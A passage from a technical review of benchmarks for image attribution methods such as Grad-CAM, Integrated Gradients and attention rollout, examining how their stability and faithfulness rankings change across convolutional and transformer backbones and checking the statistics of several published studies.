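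The way each network computes its class logit may explain the pattern better. *Grad-CAM++* derives its weights for networks that average their feature maps and apply a linear layer. In such a network, a channel's gradient times its summed features equals its contribution to the logit. Swin-B spreads its logit over 1,024 channels, so a single channel's contribution is rarely as low as −2. ViT-B/16 computes its logit from the class token, so the product need not equal the channel's contribution. Nobody has tested this explanation, but recording the denominators on both backbones would do so.

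Nishankar and colleagues reran both methods on 100 images to see whether a few extreme cases caused the instability. The table gives the median maximum sensitivity, with the mean in brackets:

| Backbone | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Worst Grad-CAM++ value | Undefined Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 523 | 12 |
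| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | about 23,000 | 16 |

On EfficientViT-B1, one image accounts for nearly all of Grad-CAM++'s mean of 276, and judged by the median, Grad-CAM++ is slightly more stable than Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16 the problem affects more than one image, since Grad-CAM++'s median is eight times Grad-CAM's and its mean stays above 12 without the worst image. The undefined maps are constant images with no information, and MaxViT-S produced them for most photographs. Testers should report medians and count the undefined maps, because averages can hide both problems.

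The rerun also weakens the study's claim that CAM methods are unstable under global attention. In the main results, plain Grad-CAM has a maximum sensitivity of 1.94 on ViT-B/16, seventh of the eleven methods. In the rerun, which used a different implementation, it is 0.27, which would put it second. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the change to the software and the choice of layer. The claim therefore holds for Grad-CAM++ but is doubtful for Grad-CAM.

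### A faithfulness score that separated nothing

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and measures the correlation between the total attribution in each set and the resulting drop in the class score. All 90 averages lie between −0.072 and 0.085, and the Friedman test gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.57, although this should be the most relevant measure in the study.

The settings explain much of this. Each run blacks out 224 random pixels of the image's 50,176, or 0.45%. Suppose a perfect map marks exactly the 18% of pixels that make up the object. Each random set then contains about 40 object pixels, give or take 6. To score well, the map would have to predict how the class score changes when about six more or six fewer black pixels fall on the object, while more than 200 black pixels disturb the image in every run.

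The number of runs adds noise. If a map has no relation to the class score, a correlation computed from $n$ runs still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With the study's 20 runs, the spread expected by chance is 0.23. The observed spread between images is 0.22 to 0.25, with a median of 0.234, so the score for a single image is hardly distinguishable from chance. Quantus defaults to 100 runs, which would reduce the chance spread to 0.10. The library's *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* warns that the result probably depends on the filling, the size of the sets and the number of runs.

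More runs alone wouldn't solve the problem, since averaging over 1,000 images already removes most of the random noise. Larger sets made of whole patches would change the class score more, giving the maps a larger effect to predict. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they used and leave other settings to future work.

### Checking the sample size

Nishankar and colleagues call the faithfulness correlations noise because every average is smaller than the spread between images. But the right comparison is with the standard error of the average. For 1,000 independent images it is

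$$\frac{0.234}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.007$$

The highest average, 0.085 for Grad-CAM++ on EfficientViT-B1, is more than eleven standard errors from zero. The 90 averages have a root mean square of 0.031, about four times what chance would produce. If each average really covers 1,000 images, many of these small correlations are real. The Friedman test shows only that the methods don't rank consistently across backbones.

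The pointing-game scores are also unusual. All 33 scores on PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, although with 1,000 images about half of the rounded scores should end in an odd digit. GradientSHAP has 28 scores for faithfulness, stability and sparseness on the seven transformers, all reported to three decimals. Of these, 24 end in zero, where about three would be expected. The paper does not explain either pattern.

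Some findings depend on the sample size more than others. With 1,000 images, Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 has a standard error of about 0.016, so it is clearly below the random point's 0.61. With 100 images, the standard error would be 0.05 and the difference could be due to chance. The drop from 0.98 on ResNet-50 would still be far too large to be due to chance.

Two other results need checking before anyone reuses them. The study lists 20.9 milliseconds for a SmoothGrad map and 31.9 for a plain gradient map, although SmoothGrad averages several gradient maps. Two 224×224 maps with values between 0 and 1 can't be more than 224 apart, so the sensitivities of 523 and 23,000 must be on some other scale. All of the main results come from one random seed, which matters most for methods with occasional extreme values, such as VarGrad on Swin-B (73.5, against 0.86 on PVT-v2). Nishankar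 and colleagues plan to release per-image scores once a journal accepts the paper, which would let others count the images and recompute the standard errors.

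## Checking whether other benchmarks give the same ranking

Nishankar and colleagues found a mean rank correlation of 0.35 between backbones, which seems to contradict one large benchmark and agree with another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rankings of attribution methods typically carry over well between architectures. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rankings often change with the network, even among convolutional networks. The two benchmarks can both be right because they ranked different things.

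Three other studies bear on the question. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* asks whether results carry over between datasets. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, compare transformers with convolutional networks, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares pairs of backbone and method. The table lists what each study varied, what it held fixed and how it turned scores into a ranking:

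| Benchmark | Varied | Held fixed | From scores to a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 17 methods, 20 metrics, 3 networks and 3 datasets per type of data | 50 inputs per dataset, one setting per method and type of data | ranks on each metric, then the mean rank |
| Duan and colleagues | 8 methods, 6 convolutional networks, 4 datasets, 2 removal orders | faithfulness as the only property | ranks on 26 test cases, then pairwise wins |
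| *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* | 17 methods, 14 metrics, 8 datasets | one architecture per image size | comparison with a random map on each metric |
| Daroya and colleagues | 7 methods, 4 architectures, 5 datasets | one combined metric | the score itself |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* | 4 backbones, each with its own method | deletion test, RISE as a common method | the score itself |

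### Twenty metrics in one ranking

LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, covers two-dimensional images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness and six measure stability. The three that measure complexity favour maps that concentrate on few pixels.

For each metric, LATEC takes the median of 50 scores per network and dataset, so that a few extreme inputs can't dominate. It then averages these medians over networks and datasets to rank the methods. Each method gets a mean rank across the metrics and a standard deviation, which is larger when the metrics disagree more. Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. For faithfulness on images, they did in 44% of cases on average, against about 10% expected by chance. The metrics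 therefore agree somewhat, but not enough for one to replace the others.

Expected Gradients, another name for GradientSHAP, was the most consistent of the good methods. Its faithfulness ranks passed the test on every image dataset and network. On images it had the best mean rank for stability (4.2 of 17) and the second best for faithfulness (5.9, behind DeepSHAP at 4.8). Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking regions, was also consistent, but near the bottom (14.3). Occlusion never passed the test for faithfulness. It ranked third on a metric that removes square regions, much as occlusion does, but 15th on deletion.

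Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, but it doesn't lead on every type of data. On point clouds its mean faithfulness rank was 8.0 of 14, about the middle. LIME ranked 14.7 of 17 on images but had the best rank on point clouds, 5.2 of 14.

The claim that rankings carry over between architectures has weaker support for stability than for faithfulness. LATEC ranks methods separately for its two convolutional networks and its one image transformer, DeiT. For the 14 methods that run on both types of network, the published ranks have a correlation of 0.72 for faithfulness but only 0.35 for stability. Grad-CAM++ falls from fourth to 11th on faithfulness. Grad-CAM falls from third to joint sixth on faithfulness and from joint first to joint ninth on stability. Klein and colleagues do name CAM methods and relevance propagation as exceptions to the claim.

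The later results of Nishankar and colleagues confirm the exception for CAM methods and narrow the general claim. LATEC averages faithfulness over eleven metrics and three datasets before comparing architectures, which removes much of the noise that lowers single-metric correlations. It also has no linear-attention networks, the kind on which Grad-CAM failed most clearly.

### How one more metric reverses a result

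Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM show how much a mean rank depends on the choice of metrics. These are their ranks among LATEC's 17 methods on images:

| Method | Insertion | ROAD | Mean of these two | Deletion | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 4 | 7.5 | 12 | 9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 12 | 8.5 | 1 | 6.0 |

A paper that reported only insertion and ROAD would rank Grad-CAM ahead of Integrated Gradients. Adding deletion scores for the same maps would put Integrated Gradients ahead by three ranks.

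Grad-CAM's lead on the first two metrics also depends on which other methods are in the study. Each of the two methods being compared beats the other on one metric, so they would tie if they were ranked alone. Grad-CAM comes out ahead only because seven methods rank between them on ROAD, where it wins, and five on insertion, where it loses.

Near-duplicate metrics also distort the mean. Three of LATEC's six stability metrics compare the change in a map with the change in the input, the network's internal features or its output, respectively. They rank the methods almost identically, so nearly the same test gets half the weight in the mean. If the three count as one metric, Guided Backprop rises from seventh to second on images and raw attention falls from joint third to tenth, while Expected Gradients stays first. For images, LATEC's finding that attention maps are especially stable therefore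 depends on counting the three metrics separately.

Averaging ranks across dissimilar metrics can also give a method a middling rank that matches none of its individual results. The 2020 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, but its mean faithfulness rank is 7.5, the same as that of Integrated Gradients. Klein and colleagues found that ROAD's rankings correlate negatively with those of the metrics that remove pixels step by step.

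Sufficiency, one of the eleven faithfulness metrics, hardly works on ImageNet. It checks whether images with similar maps get the same predicted class, but few images in a sample of 50 from 1,000 classes share a class. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they give sufficiency the same weight as deletion in the mean.

Agreement between metrics doesn't prove quality. The three complexity metrics agree almost perfectly, but all of them rate Grad-CAM's smooth blobs as complex because they count pixels individually, regardless of whether the pixels form a region. Klein and colleagues advise caution with these results.

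### Rankings across 26 test cases

Duan and colleagues used only convolutional networks, so none of the disagreement among their rankings comes from transformers. They removed pixels in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. They ranked eight methods on each of 26 test cases, made up of 13 pairs of network and dataset, each tested with both removal orders.

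Two rankings are counted here as strongly correlated if their rank correlation exceeds 0.8. Rankings were strongly correlated for 2 of 18 pairs of networks tested on the same dataset, and for 5 of 18 pairs of datasets tested on the same network architecture. The two removal orders never gave strongly correlated rankings. Replacing removed pixels with ROAD's estimates didn't help in the four cases tested.

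The threshold is strict, however. With eight methods, swapping only the first and fourth places lowers the correlation to 0.79. Many of the pairs that failed still had moderate correlations, so "inconsistent" here often means that a few methods changed rank.

Missingness bias probably adds to the disagreement. In the published curves for ResNet-18, accuracy is below about a third of its original level even when the least relevant pixels are removed first, so the damage to the image hides much of the difference between methods. Duan and colleagues expect a more diverse set of cases to neutralize this bias. But all their networks are convolutional, the type it affects most, and averaging doesn't cancel an error that goes in the same direction each time.

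To get one overall ranking, they compute the share of cases $P_{pq}$ in which method $p$ beats method $q$, and look for scores $\kappa$ such that

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}$$

Unlike a mean rank, this does not depend on how many other methods fall between the two. Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight scores, so the scores can usually satisfy them only approximately. The formula also fails if one method beats another in every case, because the right-hand side is then infinite.

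Gradient times input came first (2.32), followed by Integrated Gradients (2.07) and DeepLIFT (1.08). Deconvolution, an early relative of Guided Backprop, came last (−3.97). The gap of 0.25 between the top two is tiny, equivalent to the leader winning about 56% of cases, or 14 or 15 of the 26.

LATEC gives some support to this order. Of the six methods that the two benchmarks share, the same three have the best mean faithfulness ranks on images, though Guided Backprop is close behind. But gradient times input had the worst average rank in Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game, which measures localization rather than the effect of removing pixels. Gradient times input also estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, so it has an advantage in any test that removes pixels that way.

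An overall ranking can't solve the problem that Duan and colleagues identified. If the order of the methods depends on the network, a ranking averaged over networks may be wrong for each of them. The average also depends on the mix of cases, and 10 of these 26 use a single dataset of aerial and satellite images.

### From one dataset to another

The clearest reversal in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* is between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, a slower method based on DeepLIFT. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on most images for almost every metric.

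But the researchers changed the network along with the dataset, using a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. They used a ResNet-18 for all three datasets of large photographs, and the results differed less among those. This suggests that rankings carry over better between datasets when the image size and architecture stay the same, although the study didn't vary these one at a time.

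The parameter randomization test also gave different results on different datasets. XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over image segments, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets. Its inventors had run the test only on MNIST. This confirms, on real datasets, Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the test's outcome depends on the task.

Even on one dataset, a metric may rank the methods differently from image to image. The study measures this with Krippendorff's alpha,

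$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. Most metrics had fairly low values, so a ranking based on a few example images says little.

For a metric closely related to faithfulness correlation, removing random segments instead of random pixels gave the scores a much higher signal-to-noise ratio on large images.

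The study also reports high correlations between versions of the same metric with different fillings, such as 0.87 between deletion with a constant colour and deletion with blur. It calculates these correlations across images for one method at a time, so they show that an image that scores high with one filling tends to score high with the other. They don't show that the methods keep their order, so they don't contradict the wafer results, where changing the filling reordered the backbones.

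### Whether transformers give better maps

Daroya and colleagues measure whether maps change when they should. Consistency is the average structural similarity of two maps when a realistic change to the image, such as a flip or a change in brightness, leaves the prediction alone. They move the map of a flipped or rotated image back before comparing it, which the Feature Attribution Stability Suite apparently did not do. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity when the prediction does change, either because the image changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training. The final score is their harmonic mean:

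$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2\cdot\text{consistency}\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

A centred blob has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE score is 0. This fixes a major weakness of ordinary stability tests. COSE still doesn't measure faithfulness, because a method that drew a different fixed pattern for each predicted class could score well without using the image evidence.

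Daroya and colleagues conclude that most methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks. The table averages their published scores, in percent, over the five datasets:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |

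The average of the two transformers beats the average of the two convolutional networks in 34 of the 35 combinations of method and dataset. But much of that gap comes from ResNet-50, so the result is better evidence that ResNet-50 performs poorly than that convolutional networks do in general. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, is closer to Swin-T than to ResNet-50 for both Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and it beats both transformers on every dataset with Grad-CAM++.

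Grad-CAM++ also looks very different here than in the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, where it was stable on ResNet-50 and erratic on ViT-B/16. Both results can hold because maximum sensitivity penalizes only maps that change too much, while a low COSE score can also come from maps that change too little when the prediction changes.

Later work supports part of the study. Grad-CAM scored highest in 65% of the settings Daroya and colleagues tested, and it was the most stable of four methods in the 2026 stability suite. None of the later benchmarks covered here repeats the comparison of architectures with the same metric, so the claim about transformers remains largely untested.

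### Methods close to the model's own computation

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* proposes that a method's faithfulness depends on how directly it reads the operations the model uses to decide. By this standard, attention rollout is a direct method for a plain vision transformer, while Grad-CAM is less direct because it works through gradients.

The main test uses wafer maps of 64×64 pixels and networks trained from scratch. A smaller one uses MVTec AD, a set of photographs of intact and defective products, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives deletion scores with zero filling from one training run per backbone, where lower is better:

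| Backbone and its own method | Wafers, own method | Wafers, random order | Wafers, RISE | MVTec, own method | MVTec, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

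On the wafers, rollout is the only one of the four that clearly beats a random order. Resolution could explain much of this. Swin-Tiny's last grid has 2×2 cells at this image size, and the standard versions of the two convolutional networks shrink an image by the same factor. ViT-Tiny has 16×16 patches, so its map can single out defects that are too small for a four-cell map to isolate.

The researchers tried to separate these explanations by applying three methods to the same ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, attention from the last layer 0.367 and full rollout 0.211. They attribute about 42% of rollout's lead over the convolutional networks to reading attention directly and 52% to combining layers. But their example Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny is blank, which they describe as expected for a network that isn't convolutional. Wall and colleagues showed that using the wrong tensor in the last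 block produces a blank map. If the scored maps came from that tensor too, the 0.492 is not evidence about the effect of reading attention directly.

RISE is a bigger problem for a strong version of the hypothesis. It uses only the network's outputs, so no method is further from the internal computation, yet it beat all four other maps on the wafers. The researchers accept this and describe closeness as a guide to compatibility that does not guarantee the closest method is best.

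The order reversed on MVTec AD, where rollout had the worst score of the four backbones' own methods. That test used one training run and 200 images of defective products, and the study reports no score for a random order. Deletion may also work badly on this task, because a flat patch in the middle of a product can look like a defect and keep the prediction at "defective". The high scores for RISE would fit that explanation.

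LATEC offers a separate check on photographs and other images. On DeiT, Expected Gradients, which doesn't use attention weights, ranked first of 17 methods for faithfulness. Attention-based methods also did fairly well, with the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues second, rollout fourth and raw attention eighth.

### One name, several methods

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different versions of a method under the same name. For transformers, LATEC takes Grad-CAM from the same point in the last block as Nishankar and colleagues do on ViT-B/16, but it uses absolute values where ordinary Grad-CAM uses a ReLU, because many maps would otherwise be empty. A patch that counts strongly against the class is therefore bright in LATEC's map and black in the usual one. This change may explain part of Grad-CAM's fall between LATEC's convolutional networks and DeiT.

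How a model is trained could matter in the same way, but the evidence so far covers only small differences in training. Duan and colleagues ranked the methods at several points in one ResNet-18 training run and found almost the same order from epoch 100 to epoch 200. On the wafers, retraining each backbone with three random seeds left the order of the four pairs unchanged.

ViT-Tiny was trained from scratch on the wafer data but started from ImageNet weights for MVTec AD, so the reversal in ranking between the two could come from the pretraining, the images or the task. Daroya and colleagues included self-supervised versions of their networks, which first learn from unlabeled images, but used a different recipe for each architecture. To isolate the effect of the training recipe, a tester would have to train one backbone with two recipes on the same images and rank the methods on each resulting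 model.

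## Testing whether a combination keeps its gain on another backbone

Papers that propose combined maps rarely check whether the gain over the best component holds on another backbone. Published scores allow a rough check for two combinations: Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, and Iterated Integrated Attributions.

### The gain test

On each backbone, the tester scores the combined map $C$ and the best component map $m$ on the same $n$ images and takes the difference for each image:

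$$d_i = s(C, x_i) - s(m, x_i), \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

For measures where lower is better, such as deletion, the subtraction is reversed so that a positive gain always means the combination performed better. The standard error of the gain is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

Subtracting the two maps' scores image by image makes the test more precise because some images are easy for every map. Suppose both maps' scores have a standard deviation of 0.24 across 500 images and a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the gain is then about 0.005. With only the averages and standard deviations, a tester has to treat the scores as uncorrelated, and the standard error rises to 0.015, which is too large to detect a gain of 0.02.

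The tester should choose the best component, and any settings of the combination, on images outside the test set. Choosing the component on the test images favours whichever one scored well there by chance, which makes the gain look too small, while tuning the combination on them makes it look too large.

The reference also has to be the same component for every image on a backbone. Suppose one component scores 0.7 on half the images and 0.3 on the rest, and the other component does the reverse. Both average 0.5, but taking the better score for each image gives 0.7. A combination that scores 0.6 on every image would fall below that 0.7, although it beats either component a user could have picked in advance.

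Combinations often take more computation than their components, and extra averaging alone can improve a map. Each component should therefore get as many gradient computations or forward passes as the whole combination.

Here is the test with invented numbers, where higher is better:

| | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Component B | 0.48 | 0.58 |
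| Combined map | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gain over the average component | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gain over the best component | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The combination beats the best component by 0.05 on the convolutional network but trails it by 0.03 on the transformer, where component B alone would be the better choice. Comparing the combination with the average component would hide this loss, because it would show a gain on both backbones. Keeping component A as the reference because it won on the convolutional network would be even more misleading, since the combination beats A by 0.11 on the transformer. The tester should also report each backbone separately, because averaging 0.05 and −0.03 gives 0.01, which looks like a small general improvement.

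A small gain on the second backbone can also be inconclusive. For example, a gain of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.015 is compatible with both no gain and the full 0.05. The tester would need more images before claiming that the gain had transferred or disappeared.

### Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad

Kowsar and colleagues scored 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, using up to 5,000 images each from ImageNet and ten medical datasets. They counted only images that the classifier got right. One method combines Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad by averaging the Integrated Gradients maps of several noisy copies of an image. They also scored Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad alone, so readers can calculate the combination's gain over each.

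The table gives the gains on ImageNet, calculated from the average scores in the supplement of Kowsar and colleagues. The information curve measures how much of the classifier's confidence returns as the top-ranked regions of a blurred image are restored.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | −0.063 | +0.087 | +0.037 |
| Deletion | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.001 |
| Information curve | −0.076 | +0.001 | −0.040 |
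| Infidelity | −0.011 | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Maximum sensitivity | +0.154 | +0.104 | +0.135 |

On insertion, the combination gains on ViT-Base and CLIP but loses to SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 (0.501 against 0.564). It would gain on all three backbones if compared with the average of its two components (0.059, 0.088 and 0.068), much as in the invented example. With close to 5,000 images, the standard errors of the insertion gains are at most about 0.005 even if the two maps' scores are unrelated, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

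The choice of filling is a bigger uncertainty. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked attribution methods with nine fillings and found deletion rankings unreliable on both a ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer. The filling affected insertion rankings much more on the transformer than on the ResNet. The gain of 0.087 on ViT-Base therefore needs to be measured again with other fillings.

The infidelity scores happen to contain a check on their own noise. On ViT-Base and CLIP, Guided Backprop has exactly the same insertion, deletion and information-curve scores as the plain gradient. Guided Backprop only changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, and these transformers use a smoother function instead, so both methods produce the same map. Their infidelity scores still differ, by 0.002 on ViT-Base and 0.004 on CLIP. The loss of 0.002 on ViT-Base is therefore no larger than the difference between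 two runs of the same method. (Guided Grad-CAM has a related problem. On such a transformer it becomes Grad-CAM multiplied by the plain gradient, which is a different combination under the same name.)

Maximum sensitivity is the only measure on which the combination gains on all three backbones, but some of the sensitivity scores are odd. SmoothGrad is less stable than the plain gradient on every backbone, although averaging over noisy copies should make a map more stable. On the medical transformer, the combination has a sensitivity of exactly 0.000 on seven of the ten datasets. A working method should almost never return identical maps for two different images, so the maps may have been blank or the calculation may have failed. Kowsar and colleagues attribute another zero, for occlusion on ResNet-50, to its deterministic sliding window, but the plain gradient is also deterministic and has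 a sensitivity of 0.477 there. The combination's ImageNet values are all above zero, so the gain may be real, but someone should inspect the maps before relying on it.

The amount of computation the combination used is also unclear. The paper gives 50 path steps for each of 25 noisy copies, or 1,250 gradient computations per image, while the supplement gives 25 steps and 5 copies, or 125. Integrated Gradients alone used 50 computations and SmoothGrad 25, so the combination used between 2.5 and 50 times as many as a component. On ResNet-50, the combination still loses on insertion. On ViT-Base, a fair comparison would give SmoothGrad at least 125 copies, though the extra copies probably wouldn't close the whole gap, since Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50.

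### Two versions of the same ranking

Kowsar and colleagues also combine their six measures into an average rank, but the paper and the supplement give different values for ImageNet. Lower is better:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, supplement | 5.67 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| SmoothGrad, supplement | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.50 |
| Combination, supplement | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
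| Integrated Gradients, paper | 5.50 | 6.67 | 5.67 |
| SmoothGrad, paper | 4.50 | 4.50 | 2.83 |
| Combination, paper | 6.00 | 5.17 | 5.50 |

The combination beats both components on ViT-Base and CLIP according to the supplement's ranks, but loses to SmoothGrad on all three backbones according to the paper's. The supplement is the safer source because the combination's ranks there follow from the scores printed beside them. The paper's table also contains overall ranks of 12, though the study has only 11 methods, so the table may come from an earlier version of the study that included another method.

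The discrepancy affects the paper's advice to use SmoothGrad for natural images on CLIP. That advice is based on the rank of 2.83, but SmoothGrad's rank in the supplement is 5.50. Both versions also count the information curve twice. The sixth measure should track whether the classifier is right rather than how confident it is, but its averages and standard deviations are identical to the information curve's in every table.

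### Medical images

On the medical datasets, the combination's gain depends on the images as well as the backbone. On insertion, it beats both components for 3 of the 10 datasets with ResNet-50, 7 with the medical transformer and 6 with CLIP. On deletion, the counts are 5, 3 and 2, in the same order. It beats both components on both measures in only 2 of the 30 pairs of dataset and backbone.

Both of those cases come from BreastMNIST, which has 156 test images, and neither is convincing. The medical transformer's and CLIP's insertion scores there differ by at most 0.008 for every method. That is odd for two different networks, so at least one set of results needs checking.

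Some of the losses are large. On eye scans with CLIP, the deletion score is 0.320 for Integrated Gradients and 0.814 for SmoothGrad. The combination scores 0.690, so adding noise removed most of Integrated Gradients' advantage over SmoothGrad.

The results on TissueMNIST and RetinaMNIST are little help in judging any method, so a gain or loss there isn't useful evidence about transfer. On TissueMNIST with the medical transformer, every method's deletion score lies between 0.389 and 0.391, including the one that integrates in random directions. The ResNet-50 classifier put almost every image from each dataset in a single class.

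### Architecture or training

Kowsar and colleagues describe ViT-Base and CLIP as sharing a ViT-B/32 backbone, but the methods rank differently on the two networks. Across all datasets, Grad-CAM comes first on ViT-Base and occlusion comes first on CLIP, which suggests that differences in training are a cause. CLIP isn't trained to separate classes directly, so its gradients may carry less information about what distinguishes the classes. Occlusion avoids this problem because it uses no gradients. Kowsar and colleagues present this explanation as an open question in their poster.

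ViT-Base and CLIP differ in more than their training. According to the supplement, the ImageNet weights for ViT-Base use 16-pixel patches and those for CLIP use 32-pixel patches. Kowsar and colleagues also removed CLIP's text encoder and don't explain where its class scores then came from, so the target scores may not be comparable. On medical images, "ViT-Base" is MedViT-Base, a separate design that mixes convolution with attention.

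Guided Backprop strongly affects how well the supplement's ImageNet rankings agree across backbones. It ranks first on ResNet-50 but last on ViT-Base and second to last on CLIP, where it is the same as the plain gradient. When it is included, the rank correlation is 0.66 between ViT-Base and CLIP, 0.28 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, and 0.36 between ResNet-50 and CLIP, which would suggest that architecture matters more than training. Without it, the same three correlations are 0.56, 0.71 and 0.70. ViT-Base then agrees more closely with ResNet-50 than with CLIP, which is consistent with an effect of training, though patch size could also be responsible.

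*DAVE* (2026), which proposes a gradient method for vision transformers, has a design better suited to isolating the effect of training. It tests the method on four classifiers with nearly the same ViT-B/16 architecture, including DeiT and the self-supervised DINO, and reports the method's localization lead over the best competing method on each. Running a combination and its components on the same four networks would show how much the combination's gain depends on training.

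### Iterated Integrated Attributions

In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) tested a combined method, IIA, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. IIA extends Integrated Gradients by fading in the network's internal features as well as the image.

On a convolutional network, the two-level version, IIA2, first fades in the image in $n$ steps. At step $j$ the last layer produces features $u_j$, whose smallest values in each channel are $r_j$. The method then fades those features in from their minimum and multiplies them by their gradients:

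$$v_{jk} = r_j + \frac{k}{n}(u_j - r_j), \qquad \text{map} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(u_j-r_j)\odot v_{jk}\odot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial v_{jk}}$$

The method averages over channels to produce the final map. On a vision transformer, it gradually scales up attention matrices instead. It also replaces the product of features and gradients with a version of attention rollout that weights attention by gradients. IIA3 adds the second-to-last layer as a third level. With 10 steps per level, IIA2 sums 100 terms and IIA3 sums 1,000.

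Barkan and colleagues also scored each part of IIA2 alone, so its gain can be calculated on two backbones. The scores below use ImageNet and a scale of 0 to 100, and the maps explain the correct class. Higher insertion and lower deletion are better:

| Version | ResNet-101, insertion | ResNet-101, deletion | ViT-B, insertion | ViT-B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading the image only | 44.54 | 15.28 | 45.86 | 16.31 |
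| Fading the last layer only | 45.38 | 14.36 | 41.66 | 18.19 |
| Both (IIA2) | 48.05 | 12.82 | 50.49 | 13.12 |
| Gain over the better part | 2.67 | 1.54 | 4.63 | 3.19 |

Which part does better depends on the backbone, as in the invented example, but IIA2 beats both parts on both backbones. It also does so on the other six measures in the paper. This is much better evidence that a gain transfers than the results for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad are.

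The insertion gain shrinks or disappears against existing methods that use similar components. Grad-CAM, which needs only one forward and one backward pass, has slightly higher insertion scores than IIA2 on ResNet-101 (48.22 to 48.05) and DenseNet-201 (51.98 to 51.90), though IIA2 has better deletion scores on both. On ViT-B, the 2021 update of Chefer and colleagues' method scores 49.65 on insertion, which reduces IIA2's lead from 4.63 to 0.84. The ablation leaves out a version without fading, which would use only the product of features and gradients (or, on ViT-B, the gradient-weighted rollout). Without that score, it's hard to tell how much the fading contributes.

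IIA3 improves on IIA2 in all four columns of the table, reaching 48.53 and 12.16 on ResNet-101 and 51.26 and 12.38 on ViT-B. Barkan and colleagues argue that its running time can match Grad-CAM's if a graphics processor is large enough to hold all 1,000 terms in one batch, but IIA3 still requires much more computation. A test that matched computation would have to give the simpler methods more of it, for instance by averaging Grad-CAM over noisy copies of the input.

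IIA2's results on a ResNet depend on whether the target score is a logit or a probability. With a logit, the gradient at the last layer is the same at every fading step. In any channel whose minimum is zero, the inner sum then only multiplies the result by 0.55, so fading the last layer hardly changes the ranking of the pixels. The published scores with and without fading that layer differ by several points, so Barkan and colleagues presumably used probabilities.

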